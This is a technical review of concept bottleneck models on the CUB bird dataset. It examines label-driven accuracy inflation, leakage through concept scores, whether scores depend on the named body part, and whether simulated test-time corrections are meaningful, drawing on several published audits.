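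The best direct estimate of the inflation comes from Saralajew and colleagues, who found that switching from class-level to instance-level labels lowered accuracy by 14.4 points for the plain bottleneck and 9.4 for the CEM. The switch removes each class's fixed list of attributes, but it also brings back the workers' mistakes, and a model trained on wrong labels should be expected to do worse. An unknown part of the accuracy that class-level labels add in this set-up therefore comes from legitimate noise removal.

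Better annotations for each photograph could separate the two effects. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) argues for instance-level labels that mark a concept as present only when it is visible in the image. Such labels would keep real differences between birds of one species without the mistakes of hurried workers. Very few exist for CUB. Collins and colleagues released their annotations as the CUB-S dataset, but it holds only 178 descriptions of photographs, fewer than one per species.

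Saralajew and colleagues didn't train a black box, so their audit doesn't directly measure the gap between a bottleneck and a black box. But a black box never uses concept labels, so its accuracy is the same with either set. The gap must therefore be larger with per-image labels than with class-level labels, by 14.4 points for their plain bottleneck and 9.4 for their CEM.

The size of the gap to a black-box model is a guess. Their plain bottleneck would end up about 17 points behind if it started 2.4 points behind, like Koh and colleagues' joint model, and about 13 behind if it started one point ahead, like the plain bottleneck that Marcou and colleagues trained on the same image network. Using a black-box score from another paper would be no more reliable, since reported scores for a CEM on ResNet-18 differ by six points even with the same labels.

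Lowering the weight on the concept loss can also shrink a joint model's gap, since at a weight of zero the model is a black box. At some weights between zero and 3, the model gives up concept accuracy for task accuracy, but none of these papers measures how this tradeoff changes with the weight on instance-level labels. A single figure for the drop in task accuracy on raw annotations therefore means little without the corresponding concept accuracy.

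## Where does the accuracy beyond the concepts come from?

Models trained on the workers' answers correctly identify far more than the 37.5% of birds that the best classifier identifies from the answers alone. Some of the excess may be legitimate, because a model can detect attributes that a worker got wrong. The rest is leakage, which is information about the label that reaches the label predictor through the concept layer but isn't part of what the concepts mean.

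Leakage can happen in two ways. The label predictor can bypass the concept scores by using other information from the network. Or the scores can carry information about the species, for example if the score for "wing colour is black" rises whenever the network recognises a crow's face. A plain bottleneck can leak only in the second way, because its label predictor has no input besides the scores. A CEM can leak in both ways, because it passes the label predictor 16 numbers per concept but shows the user a single probability.

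### Leakage without joint training

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reported that joint training puts information about the label into a model before the concept layer. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that training the concept predictor without the species loss, which had seemed the likely source, does not solve this problem.

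In one experiment, a network learned to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", from pictures of handwritten digits that included no 4s or 5s, so the correct answer was always no. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two predicted probabilities. Half the digits were odd, so guessing would have been right 50% of the time, but the network was right 69% of the time.

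The extra accuracy comes from the predicted probabilities, which depend on how far a picture lies from the network's dividing line for each concept. A picture of a 7 might get a probability of 0.002 for "is a 4", and a picture of a 6 might get 0.001. Both would be classified as "not a 4", but a classifier can use the difference to help tell 7s from 6s.

Models can predict labels even from meaningless concepts. Mahinpei and colleagues divided pictures of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 by random rules. With 100 such rules, a model could use the predicted probabilities to tell odd from even 92.4% of the time. The true yes-or-no values gave 78.3%, so rounding reduced the leakage but didn't stop it.

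Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, give a simpler example. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, so those two concepts can't distinguish them. But a network could score fur slightly higher than tail for every cat and do the reverse for every dog, which would let the label predictor identify the animal correctly.

They also measured the effect on CUB with class-level labels. They counted a photograph as correct only if the model got all 112 concepts right, which is stricter than the usual concept accuracy.

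| Model | All 112 concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Joint, λ = 1 | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Joint, λ = 0.1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Joint, λ = 0.01 | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

Lowering the concept weight λ from 1 to 0.1 raised species accuracy by 7.3 points without improving the concept predictions by this measure. The gain probably came through the exact values of the scores. At λ = 0.01, the model almost never predicted every concept correctly but still classified 82% of the birds correctly.

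The two hard models pass only zeros and ones to the label predictor. Havasi and colleagues proposed the autoregressive version to capture correlations between concepts without leakage. It predicts the concepts one after another, using earlier predictions as input for later ones, and its accuracy is high. With class-level labels, the first few dozen concepts may already identify the species, which would let the model predict the rest of the class code regardless of what the photograph shows. The scores fit this explanation, because the model gets the full list of concepts right almost exactly as often as it gets the species right.

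Havasi and colleagues came close to this point. They found that the true concept labels could still become more useful for identifying the species even after they contained all the information about it in the photograph. They suggested that a label can give a bird's belly colour even when its belly is out of view.

### Does the label predictor bypass the scores?

Saralajew and colleagues tested for a bypass with linear probes that predict the species from a frozen model's concept scores alone. The bypass gap is the accuracy that such a probe fails to recover:

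bypass gap = model's own task accuracy − probe accuracy

They fitted further probes to the rounded scores and, for the CEM, to the concept vectors that its label predictor receives.

| | CEM, class-level | CEM, instance-level | Plain bottleneck, class-level | Plain bottleneck, instance-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own accuracy | 76.9% | 67.5% | 72.6% | 58.2% |
| Probe on scores | 69.7% | 52.2% | 69.0% | 57.2% |
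| Bypass gap (points) | 7.2 | 15.3 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| Probe on rounded scores | 69.5% | 38.8% | 68.5% | 52.1% |
| Probe on concept vectors | 75.0% | 68.6% | – | – |

The CEM uses information that isn't in its scores. A weak probe can't explain the gap, because the same kind of probe nearly matches the model's accuracy when given the concept vectors. The probe is more accurate with the vectors than with the scores, by 5.3 points under class-level labels and 16.3 under instance-level labels. These differences aren't exact measures of information, but they agree well with the bypass gaps.

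Saralajew and colleagues warn against comparing the plain bottleneck's gaps with the CEM's, because the bottleneck's label predictor was trained together with the image network, while the probe used frozen scores. They still take the bottleneck's 3.6-point gap as a sign that it depends partly on other pathways. That is hard to accept, because its label predictor receives only the scores. The gap more likely shows how far off the method can be when there is no bypass. An error of that size would make about half of the CEM's class-level gap doubtful, but not the 15.3-point gap.

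The CEM's gap doubled with instance-level labels because the accuracy of the probe on its scores fell by 17.5 points, while the CEM's own accuracy fell by only 9.4. Class-level labels make the scores encode the species, so the vectors have little to add. With instance-level labels, the scores identify the species less well, and the label predictor relies more on the vectors. This may be another reason why the CEM lost less accuracy than the plain bottleneck.

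The instance-level columns also give a rough breakdown of the excess accuracy. For the CEM, about 15 points come from information outside the concept scores and another 13 from the scores' exact values. After rounding the scores, 38.8% accuracy remains, close to the 37.5% reference.

The plain bottleneck still identifies 52.1% of the birds when its scores are rounded to zeros and ones, whereas a linear classifier given the workers' own zeros and ones identifies about 32%. Neither a bypass nor fine gradations in the scores can explain this 20-point difference. Either the model detects the attributes more reliably than the workers did, or its rounded scores partly encode the species.

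### Four ways for the species to get into the scores

Saralajew and colleagues identify four design choices that could let species information into the concept scores.

A feature's receptive field is the part of the image that can affect it. In a standard network such as ResNet-50, the receptive field covers most or all of the photograph, so the score for "leg colour is black" can depend on the bird's face or the sea in the background.

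Standard models also compute a single set of features and derive all 112 scores from it. This favours features that help with many concepts at once, so the scores may rise and fall together.

The way a model calculates its scores matters too. A standard score multiplies three things:

score = length of the feature vector × length of the concept's weight vector × cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the two vectors, and its cosine measures how well the features match the concept. A longer feature vector makes all the scores more extreme even if the match is no better, so its length could carry information about the species.

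Finally, joint training lets the species loss change the concept scores directly.

To test the effect of vector length, Saralajew and colleagues trained a standard bottleneck with and without fixed lengths. Fixing both lengths at 1 cut task accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%, while concept accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 81.6%. They conclude that length carries species information. But the model without fixed lengths was already poor, with a concept accuracy barely above the roughly 80% it would get by always answering "absent". Fixed lengths also confine the scores to between −1 and 1, which may simply make the model hard to train. And models with fixed lengths can still carry species information, since every model in the main experiment has them and a probe on the best one reaches 72% accuracy.

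### Shrinking the visible patch

The main experiment varies the other three choices. Each model computes features at many locations in the photograph, compares them with a learned vector for each concept, and keeps the best match as that concept's score. Most of the models train only on the class-level concept labels, without the species loss. A linear probe then measures how well the frozen scores identify the species. The probe receives only these scores, so no model can bypass them.

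Saralajew and colleagues limited the receptive field by replacing ResNet-50 with BagNet, in which each feature depends on one small square patch. The photographs are cropped around the bird and are 224 pixels wide, so a 33-pixel patch covers about 2% of the picture.

| Visible patch | Concept accuracy | Concept AUC | Probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 92.9% | 72.1% |
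| 33 pixels | 90.4% | 83.2% | 42.8% |
| 17 pixels | 84.0% | 80.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 pixels | 76.2% | 74.0% | 15.9% |

Replacing the full image with 33-pixel patches lowers probe accuracy by 29 points, by far the largest effect of any single change to the full-image model. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the full-image scores comes from beyond a local patch. Their results don't quite support "most", since probe accuracy with 33-pixel patches is still about 60% of its full-image value. It falls below half of that value only with smaller patches, which also make concept predictions poor. With 9-pixel patches, concept accuracy is lower than always answering "absent" would give.

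Small patches also remove legitimate evidence. A person needs to see much of the bird to call it "duck-like", and several feathers to call a wing striped. The 33-pixel model makes about six more concept mistakes per photograph than the full-image model. In some of those cases it may have correctly left out a typical trait that the photograph doesn't show. In others it probably missed a visible shape or pattern. The experiment can't distinguish the two, so the 29 points don't measure leakage alone.

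Even with small patches, a model can predict a concept from the wrong part of the bird. The best match for "wing colour is black" can come from any patch in the photograph, including one that shows the head.

### Joint training and shared features

Adding the species loss to the 33-pixel model raised probe accuracy from 42.8% to 55.0% and lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%. The scores identified the species more accurately, even though they had become less accurate at predicting the concepts they are named after. This is the clearest evidence in the audit that the species loss can change what a score measures.

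Joint training doesn't always reduce concept accuracy this much. The audit's joint bottleneck on the full image had a concept accuracy of 94.8%, and Koh and colleagues' joint model predicted the concepts slightly better than their sequential one. The difference is probably that a model given the whole bird can satisfy both losses by recognising the species, which determines the class-level labels, while a model limited to small patches has to trade one loss off against the other. The relative weight of the two losses presumably matters as well.

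Contrary to what the list of design choices would suggest, probe accuracy fell when all concepts had to use the same features, from 72% to 65% with the full image and from 43% to 21% with 33-pixel patches. Concept accuracy also fell, by about 13 points in both cases. Saralajew and colleagues attribute this to the fixed vector lengths, which prevent a single feature vector from pointing towards both "wing colour is black" and "wing pattern is striped" unless the two concepts' vectors are nearly the same. Sharing may still encourage leakage in ordinary models, but this experiment doesn't show it.

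Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that their grid has gaps. They tested seven of the 16 possible combinations of four patch sizes, two ways of computing features and two training schemes. They tried joint training only with 33-pixel patches, so the results don't show how much it adds when the model uses the full image. BagNet and ResNet-50 may also differ in more than their receptive fields. The audit therefore presents the results as evidence about mechanisms, not as an exact division of the accuracy among causes.

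### Does the fully constrained model match the workers' answers?

The fully constrained model combines 33-pixel patches, separate features for each concept, fixed vector lengths, and no species loss. Its probe accuracy is 42.8% with class-level labels and 25.2% with instance-level labels. Saralajew and colleagues place both figures within the "reference band" around 37% and conclude that the constrained scores contain roughly as much species information as the annotations.

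The comparison mixes two sets of labels. The 37.5% is the best result from classifiers that received instance-level labels, so it should be compared with the constrained model's 25.2% on those labels, which is 12 points lower. Part of that difference comes from the type of classifier, since a neural network reached 37.5% and the probe is linear. The linear classifier trained on the workers' answers got about 32%, which is still seven points higher than the constrained model.

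The 42.8% should be compared with a different reference, the 100% that classifiers score on class-level labels. By that standard, the constrained model recovers less than half of what its training labels contain. The band's width is also not stated, and a band that includes both 25% and 43% is too wide to test much.

The model has to find the attributes in small patches, while the classifiers are given them, so falling short of the reference doesn't count against the model. But the result doesn't show that removing the four sources of leakage lowers a model's accuracy to the level of the annotations. Even an exact match would prove little, because a model could reach 37% with scores based on the wrong parts of the bird.

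Probe accuracy is also only an approximate measure of information. Rounding the constrained model's class-level scores raised probe accuracy from 42.8% to 46.0%. Rounding can't add information, so the linear probe must have missed some of the information in the original scores.

Training a full-image model on the workers' answers, without the species loss, and fitting the same probe would help explain the plain bottleneck's 52.1%. The grid doesn't include such a model. All seven of its models were trained on class-level labels, and only the fully constrained one was also trained on the workers' answers. If the probe then identified about 32% of the birds from the rounded scores, joint training would be the likely source of the excess. If it still identified about 50%, the cause would have to be the full view of the bird, more reliable detection of the attributes, or both.

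### The amount of leakage depends on the labels

In symbols, Espinosa Zarlenga's condition for task leakage compares what a score Ĉᵢ and the true concept Cᵢ contain about the label Y:

I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

On CUB, the right-hand side depends heavily on which labels count as true. If a fifth of the species have a concept, its class-level label contains 0.72 bits of information about the species. A worker's answer contains roughly 0.16 bits, based on the earlier estimates that workers contradict about 32% of the "present" labels and 14% of the "absent" ones, or somewhat more if the contradictions are concentrated in certain species. A score that always equalled the class-level label would therefore have no leakage if the class-level labels count as true, but a great deal if the workers' answers do.

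*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) avoids this problem by generating artificial data in which the label depends on the true concepts and on a separate leakage term. The experimenter can set how much information lies outside the concepts and check whether a measure detects it. This check isn't possible with CUB, because there is no reliable record of the attributes visible in each photograph.

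### The case for allowing leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept lists for real tasks nearly always omit something that matters, so a model that uses only the listed concepts loses accuracy, and few people will accept a much less accurate model. The better aim is "benign" leakage, in which the extra information makes up for what the concepts leave out and the information about each concept stays in a part of the model that a person can overwrite.

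To show that this is possible, Espinosa Zarlenga kept only 22 of CUB's concepts and added 500 unlabelled numbers to the bottleneck. An extra training loss penalized the species errors that remained after the correct concept values replaced the predicted ones. The leaky model reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck, and predicted the concepts almost as well (an AUC of 93.7% against 93.9%).

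The two models also seemed to use the concepts in similar ways. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. The two lists shared 4.3 inputs on average, about the same as lists from two training runs of the ordinary bottleneck (4.5). Without the extra loss, the overlap was only 2.0. Espinosa Zarlenga asks why the leaky model shouldn't count as interpretable if the ordinary bottleneck does.

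One answer is that the five largest weights don't show how much the 500 unlabelled numbers contribute together. They must contribute a lot, since the model is 26 points more accurate than one without them. A user who reads the top five concepts therefore gets only part of the explanation. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts this but replies that a partial explanation is still useful, and that the less accurate model doesn't provide a better one. This reply is good when the extra information has a separate place in the model, as it does here. Havasi and colleagues took a similar approach in 2022, adding 100 unnamed yes-or-no values to their hard model so that missing information wouldn't have to pass through the concept scores.

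The reply is less convincing when the extra information is inside a score named after a concept. The experiment can't rule this out, because its 22 concepts still have class-level labels, which a model can predict by recognising the species.

Saralajew and colleagues agree that some leakage can be benign. They ask only that researchers find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga sets aside one possible source, shortcuts based on misleading correlations, as a problem of neural networks in general. On CUB, this source is hard to set aside, because a model that infers the colour of a hidden wing from the bird's face is scored as correct on that concept.

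## Do the concept scores depend on the body part they name?

In models trained on class-level labels, concept scores mostly do not depend on the body part they name. Researchers call a concept score "grounded" if it depends on the visual evidence that a person would use for that concept. In the 2026 audit by Saralajew and colleagues, one such model's strongest evidence lay near the named part in 80% of cases for head concepts and 18% for body concepts. Training the same model on the workers' answers for each photograph changed these figures to 59% and 46%.

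### Why the head can stand in for the tail

Under class-level labels, any cue to the species predicts all 112 concepts. The head is a good cue because it is visible in most photographs and has many of the markings that separate similar species.

Suppose a species has a notched tail, but the tail is out of view in 6 of its 24 training photographs. The class-level label is still "notched tail" in all 24. Training therefore favours recognising the species from its head, which gives the right label for all 24 photographs, over detecting the tail, which is possible in only 18.

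The workers' instance-level labels weaken the incentive to use this shortcut but don't remove it. A worker who can't see the tail will usually leave "notched tail" unmarked, so predicting it from the head is now a mistake in those six photographs. Predicting it from the head is still correct in the other 18.

### Where the scores peak

Saralajew and colleagues tested this on their fully constrained model, which computes each concept score from a single 33-pixel patch. For each concept in a photograph, they:

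1. found the centre of the patch that produced the score;
2. measured its distance from the CUB keypoint for the named part, using the nearer one for paired parts such as wings;
3. divided that distance by 224, the width of the picture in pixels, and counted a hit if the result was below 0.15.

The threshold is about 34 pixels. A circle of that radius covers about 7% of the picture, so a randomly placed peak would score roughly 0.07.

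The test includes a concept only if it is present, the worker rated their certainty as "probably" or "definitely", the model predicted it, and the keypoint is visible. It leaves out size, overall shape and primary colour, which don't belong to any one part.

| Named part | Hits, class-level training | Hits, instance-level training |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Body | 0.18 | 0.46 |
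| Wing | 0.21 | 0.39 |
| Tail | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Leg | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| All parts | 0.42 | 0.48 |

A model whose peaks all fell on the head would score well on head concepts whatever it had learned about them, so the 0.80 doesn't show that class-level training teaches those concepts especially well. The tail and leg scores are lower than random placement would give, which fits with peaks falling on the head regardless of the concept.

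Instance-level training spreads the peaks more evenly over the bird, but tails and legs remain near or below chance. Saralajew and colleagues suggest that these parts are too small and too close to the edge of the image for the model's coarse grid of patches.

A stricter test uses pairs of concepts that share a description but name different parts, such as a black wing and a black crown. It measures how often the peak for one concept is closer to its own part than to the other part. This happened only 51.9% of the time after class-level training and 56.9% after instance-level training, compared with 50% by chance. Some of these failures are understandable, since a small patch of black feathers may look the same on the wing and the crown.

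This comparison is the most direct evidence of how voting affects concept scores, because the architecture, photographs and concepts stay the same. However, part of the improvement may come from how instance-level training weighted the answers, giving less weight to uncertain ones, from 1 for "definitely" down to 0.1 for "not visible". The scored pairs also differ, with about 68,000 for the class-level model and 77,000 for the instance-level one.

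### Blurring the named part

A CEM has no patch-by-patch scores to trace, so Saralajew and colleagues tested it by blurring the body part that a concept names. If the concept's score depends on that part, blurring it should lower the score more than blurring a random area or an unrelated part. They ran the test on a CEM and on the fully constrained model, both trained on class-level labels.

| | CEM | Fully constrained model |
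|---|---|---|
| Range of the scores | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Average drop when the named part is blurred | 0.034 | 0.437 |
| Extra drop compared with a random area | 0.017 | 0.355 |
| Extra drop compared with an unrelated part | 0.003 | 0.153 |

Blurring the named part barely changed the CEM's concept scores, but it changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases. This is possible because the concept vectors that the label predictor uses can change while the scores stay the same. A user who looked only at the scores couldn't tell why the predicted species changed.

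The 0.034 drop may understate how much the CEM's evidence changed, because the sigmoid shrinks differences between high logits. But it would shrink the drop for every blur, and blurring an unrelated part lowered the score about nine tenths as much as blurring the right one. The 19.4% is harder to interpret, because Saralajew and colleagues compare the score drops, but not the changes in species, with those from control blurs.

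Class-level training also rewards scores that stay the same when a part is hidden, because the labels don't change. The audit didn't repeat the blurring test on a CEM trained on instance-level labels, so we don't know whether such labels would make its scores more responsive.

Blurring did lower the fully constrained model's scores, but mainly when the named part was on the head. The average drop was 0.755 for parts on the head and 0.135 for parts elsewhere.

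### Earlier tests with saliency maps and masks

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* raised the problem in 2021 using saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel influences a score. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg with all three methods. This happened with independent as well as joint training, so the species loss can't be the only cause. But the evidence was a handful of pictures, and the paper warned that saliency methods might not suit concept bottlenecks.

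Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, built a benchmark to test whether concept scores depend on the named part. They drew a 90-pixel box around the peak of each concept's saliency map and checked whether it contained the part's keypoint. For plain bottlenecks trained on the voted labels, the box contained the keypoint in only 11.7% to 26.2% of cases, depending on the image network. If the pictures were 224 pixels wide, as is usual for these networks, the box covers about 16% of the picture, so these results are not far from chance. In one example, removing a bird's head from the picture lowered the predicted probability of a grey forehead only from 86.4% to 82.7%.

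Saliency maps are approximate, so tests that change the picture are more convincing. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) masked either the region a concept refers to or the region of an unrelated concept, then measured the average change in the concept's score. In one example, masking a bird's tail didn't change the predicted tail colour.

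They also used everyday scenes from COCO, where a concept might be whether the picture contains a bowl, and synthetic pictures of squares and triangles chosen independently of each other.

| Pictures | Model | Change, own region masked | Change, unrelated region masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | Plain bottleneck | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO | Plain bottleneck | 0.144 | 0.095 |
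| COCO | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 |
| Synthetic shapes | Plain bottleneck | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Synthetic shapes | CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |

The plain bottleneck used the right region when the others contained no useful information. On the synthetic shapes, masking the right region had about ten times the effect of masking another, but on CUB the two effects were almost equal. We would expect this from a model that learns to use whatever predicts the label.

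The CEM responded about equally to both masks even on the synthetic shapes, where it had no shortcut to learn. So class-level labels may not be the only reason for its flat scores in the audit.

Raman and colleagues also proved a result about when a model can predict a concept without looking at it. Suppose a model knows some other concepts perfectly, and these provide s clues to the missing one. Each clue is available in at least a share β of pictures and is wrong at most a share α of the time when it is available. Some predictor that uses only those clues then has

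error ≤ α + (1 − β)^s

With 20 clues, each available in 20% of pictures and wrong 2% of the time, the error is at most about 3%. This bound assumes the clues are independent, which bird attributes aren't. But with class-level labels, the species itself is an even better clue.

Models can fail these tests without using CUB's attribute labels. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, tested two existing "label-free" models, which use other AI models to list concepts and judge which are present. When the researchers blacked out the region a concept referred to, the models kept 87% and 90% of the concept's score on CUB. Voting on the workers' answers can't explain this, because these models don't use the resulting labels. Attributes and species also go together in real birds, and that may be enough for a model to learn the shortcut.

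### Birds with one attribute swapped

Masked birds look unnatural, and the black rectangle may itself distort a model's predictions. *SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) replaces an attribute instead of hiding it, using synthetic images such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. A model that uses the crown's appearance should predict yellow, while one that identifies the species and fills in its usual traits should predict blue.

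Given such requests, image generators tend to draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues got around this by generating two pictures in parallel from the same random noise, one of a blue jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. In the early steps they averaged the similar parts of the two pictures, then gradually let the pictures develop separately. This carried the yellow crown over to the jay, and they discarded the other picture.

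Bader and colleagues generated 500 pictures for each combination of species and attribute. They used an AI model that answers questions about images to check for the new attribute, and kept the 50 pictures in which the model was most confident. People then checked 40 pictures per attribute, and any attribute that was clearly visible in fewer than 90% of them was dropped. The final set has 38,400 pictures covering 33 species, 32 new attributes and 768 combinations. They tested the bottleneck models on the 17 new attributes that are among the usual 112 concepts.

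| Model | Training labels | Reports the new attribute | Still reports the removed attribute | Concept accuracy on CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Class-level | 40.8% | 48.4% | 96.7% |
| Joint | Class-level | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.9% |
| CEM | Class-level | 45.7% | 12.8% | 81.3% |
| Independent | Instance-level | 32.8% | 26.4% | 85.3% |
| Joint | Instance-level | 27.1% | 32.9% | 86.0% |
| People | – | 94.0% | 3.2% | – |

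The two plain bottlenecks trained on class-level labels had a concept accuracy of about 97% on CUB, but they predicted the removed attribute more often than the one shown in the picture. For the blue jay with a yellow crown, a bottleneck's output exactly matched the blue jay's class code, which is also what a lookup table would give.

Bader and colleagues point out that every bottleneck detected the new attribute less than half the time, which is worse than a coin toss. A coin toss is too demanding a baseline, because a model that guessed "present" 20% of the time, about as often as the class-level labels mark an attribute present, would detect only 20% of the new attributes. It is more informative to compare how often a model reports the new attribute with how often it reports the removed one, though the two columns may not cover exactly the same concepts.

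By that measure, instance-level labels help. The independent model went from predicting the new attribute 7.6 points less often than the removed one to predicting it 6.4 points more often. The joint model still predicted the new attribute less often, but the gap shrank from 11.7 points to 5.8. However, both models also detected the new attribute less often than they did with class-level labels, so class-level labels explain only part of the failure. Noisy labels probably made the models less likely to predict "present" in general.

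The CEM's concept accuracy on CUB is 81.3%, barely above the roughly 80% that always answering "absent" would give, even though it seems to do best here. Saralajew and colleagues got about 95% from their CEM, so this one may have been poorly trained. Another model in the study, with a separate network for each concept, never reported a removed attribute, but it detected only 0.4% of the new ones because it almost always answered "absent". A single column of results can therefore be misleading.

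The use of synthetic images may also explain some of the failures. The new attributes are clearly visible, since people identified 94% of them. Bader and colleagues also chose only species whose generated pictures an ordinary bird classifier always recognised, so a network trained on photographs can recognise birds in the generator's style. But those pictures were unedited, and that classifier wasn't a concept bottleneck model. Testing the same bottleneck models on unedited synthetic birds would show how much the style alone lowers concept accuracy. The published results don't include that test.

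Editing also sometimes changed more than one attribute. For 27 of the 33 species, people judged more than half of the edited pictures they checked to be faithful to the original bird, but only ten species had more than 90% judged faithful. If an edited grebe no longer looks like a grebe, a wrong concept score doesn't show that the model is reproducing the attribute list it learned for grebes.

General models that match pictures with text, such as CLIP, also did poorly, although they hadn't trained on CUB's class-level labels. When choosing among all the attributes in a group, the best model picked the new attribute 46.8% of the time, compared with 9.3% for guessing. All of them picked the removed attribute in 18% to 27% of cases, at least twice as often as guessing. Unusual combinations of attributes are evidently hard for models trained on ordinary pictures, whatever labels they used.

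### Forcing a model to use the right part

Models can locate concepts more accurately even when trained on class-level labels. Huang and colleagues built a bottleneck that searches each picture for 2,000 learned patterns and predicts the concepts from the best matches. An extra training loss pulls together the locations of concepts that name the same part and pushes apart those that name different parts. With ResNet-18, the share of concepts located correctly rose from 22.6% to 62.8%, and species accuracy rose from 77.2% to 78.6%. Some of the localization improvement may come from the measurement, since they read locations directly from their own model but estimated them with saliency maps for the plain bottleneck.

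Jeon and colleagues trained a label-free bottleneck to tie each concept to matching regions of the picture. When they blacked out the region relevant to a concept, the concept kept 79% of its score, so the model was apparently drawing much of its evidence from elsewhere.

Ramachandram (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Concept Bottleneck Models via Part-Factorized Attention*, builds the link between concepts and parts into the architecture. The model has 12 units, each named after a part, and it predicts "wing colour is black" from the wing unit's output alone. Each unit has its own attention over the image. An additional loss trains that attention towards the right keypoint, using however many of the training photographs have keypoints.

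| Training photographs with keypoints | Units looking at the right part | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 86.4% |
| 27 | 52.8% | 88.5% |
| 54 | 60.1% | 88.7% |
| 5,394 | 70.4% | 88.9% |

Naming a unit "wing" and connecting it to the wing concepts wasn't enough to make it locate the wing. Keypoints for 27 photographs, about 0.5% of the training set, produced most of the improvement. Species accuracy changed by only 2.5 points across the whole range, so it is a poor indicator of whether a model locates body parts correctly.

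A score can also depend on other body parts even when its part unit attends to the wing. The model builds on DINOv3, an image network that mixes information between patches before the part units receive them, so the features at the wing can contain information about the head, unlike those in the fully constrained model.

The species loss can also distort the scores. With keypoints for all training photographs, joint training reached 89.0% species accuracy, compared with 77.1% when the species loss couldn't change the concept scores. Corrupting half of the concepts at random barely affected the jointly trained model but eliminated nearly all of the other model's accuracy. Ramachandram attributes the difference to species information in the exact size of the joint model's scores, although the joint model's units focused on the right part more often (70.8% against 64.2%).

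## Do corrections at test time show what they seem to show?

On CUB, corrections at test time mostly do not show what they seem to show. In the usual experiment, a simulated expert corrects some of a model's concept predictions, and the model then identifies more birds correctly. But the expert's answers come from the class-level labels, so each correction also partly reveals the species. When researchers use answers that people gave about the photograph itself, a few corrections help little, and further ones can make the model less accurate.

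The main benefit of a bottleneck to users, even if it reduces accuracy, is that they can correct a concept, or "intervene" on it. Koh and colleagues had in mind people who can judge a concept such as wing colour more easily than they can name the species.

### The 2020 procedure

Koh and colleagues replaced the person with a program that looks up the answers. For each test photograph, the program:

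1. picks one of the 28 attribute groups at random, such as wing colour;
2. looks up the class-level labels for all the concepts in that group;
3. overwrites the model's scores for those concepts and recomputes the species;
4. moves on to another group.

The program corrects whole groups because a person asked about a wing would name its colour rather than answer a yes-or-no question for each possible colour. It corrects the groups in random order because the team had retrained the models on the validation photographs, which left none for working out a better order.

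The label predictors in the sequential and joint models take logits as input instead of zeros and ones, so a correction must be converted to a logit before it overwrites a score. For each concept, Koh and colleagues collected the model's logits on the training photographs and used the 5th percentile for "absent" and the 95th for "present".

This probably works badly for rare concepts. A concept that only ten species have is present in about 5% of the photographs. If the model ranks photographs well, the 95th percentile falls at the border between those with the concept and those without, so correcting the concept to "present" may give it a score that barely indicates presence.

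Corrections substantially improved the accuracy of the independent model, though only after several groups had been corrected. They didn't improve the standard joint model, which Koh and colleagues attribute partly to the ad hoc percentiles. A joint model that passes on probabilities, and so can take a corrected 0 or 1 directly, did benefit. But before any corrections, that model was 4.9 points behind the black box and the independent model was 6.5 points behind. The standard joint model was only 2.4 points behind, so none of the 2020 models combined such a small gap with a benefit from corrections.

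Koh and colleagues warned that their CUB results were "still optimistic" because they had assumed that experts make no mistakes and that all birds of a species share the same concept values.

### Two rules for hidden parts

The paper gives two different rules for body parts that the photograph doesn't show. According to the main text, the program replaces a concept only if it is visible, but according to the appendix, the program sets hidden concepts to 0, regardless of the class-level label.

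When a black tern's wings are out of view, the main text's rule leaves the model's wing-colour scores unchanged, while the appendix's rule marks the wings as not black.

Shin and colleagues tested the second rule on photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. Instead, the species error kept rising, to more than seven times its starting value. They describe setting hidden concepts to 0 as common practice, so some published results may understate the benefit of class-level corrections.

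### What the simulated expert knows

If the program corrects every concept without zeroing the hidden ones, the label predictor receives the species' complete class code. Shin and colleagues found that this reduced the error on CUB to 0%. Expert birders reached only about 93% accuracy in the small trial that Branson and colleagues mention. On SkinCon, a set of skin photographs with concepts labelled separately for each image, correcting every concept still left an error of about 29%.

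Corrections would raise accuracy just as well if each species' labels had been assigned by coin toss, since 15 corrections would single out the right species among 200 more than 99% of the time. A rise in accuracy under class-level corrections therefore doesn't show that the concepts describe the bird.

A person who can't name the species can only report what the photograph shows. The workers who did this for CUB disagreed with the class code on about 20 of the 112 concepts. A careful birdwatcher would make fewer mistakes, but would still describe an unusual bird differently from its code. A person could match the program on every photograph only by already knowing the species, and could then enter its name instead of correcting the concepts.

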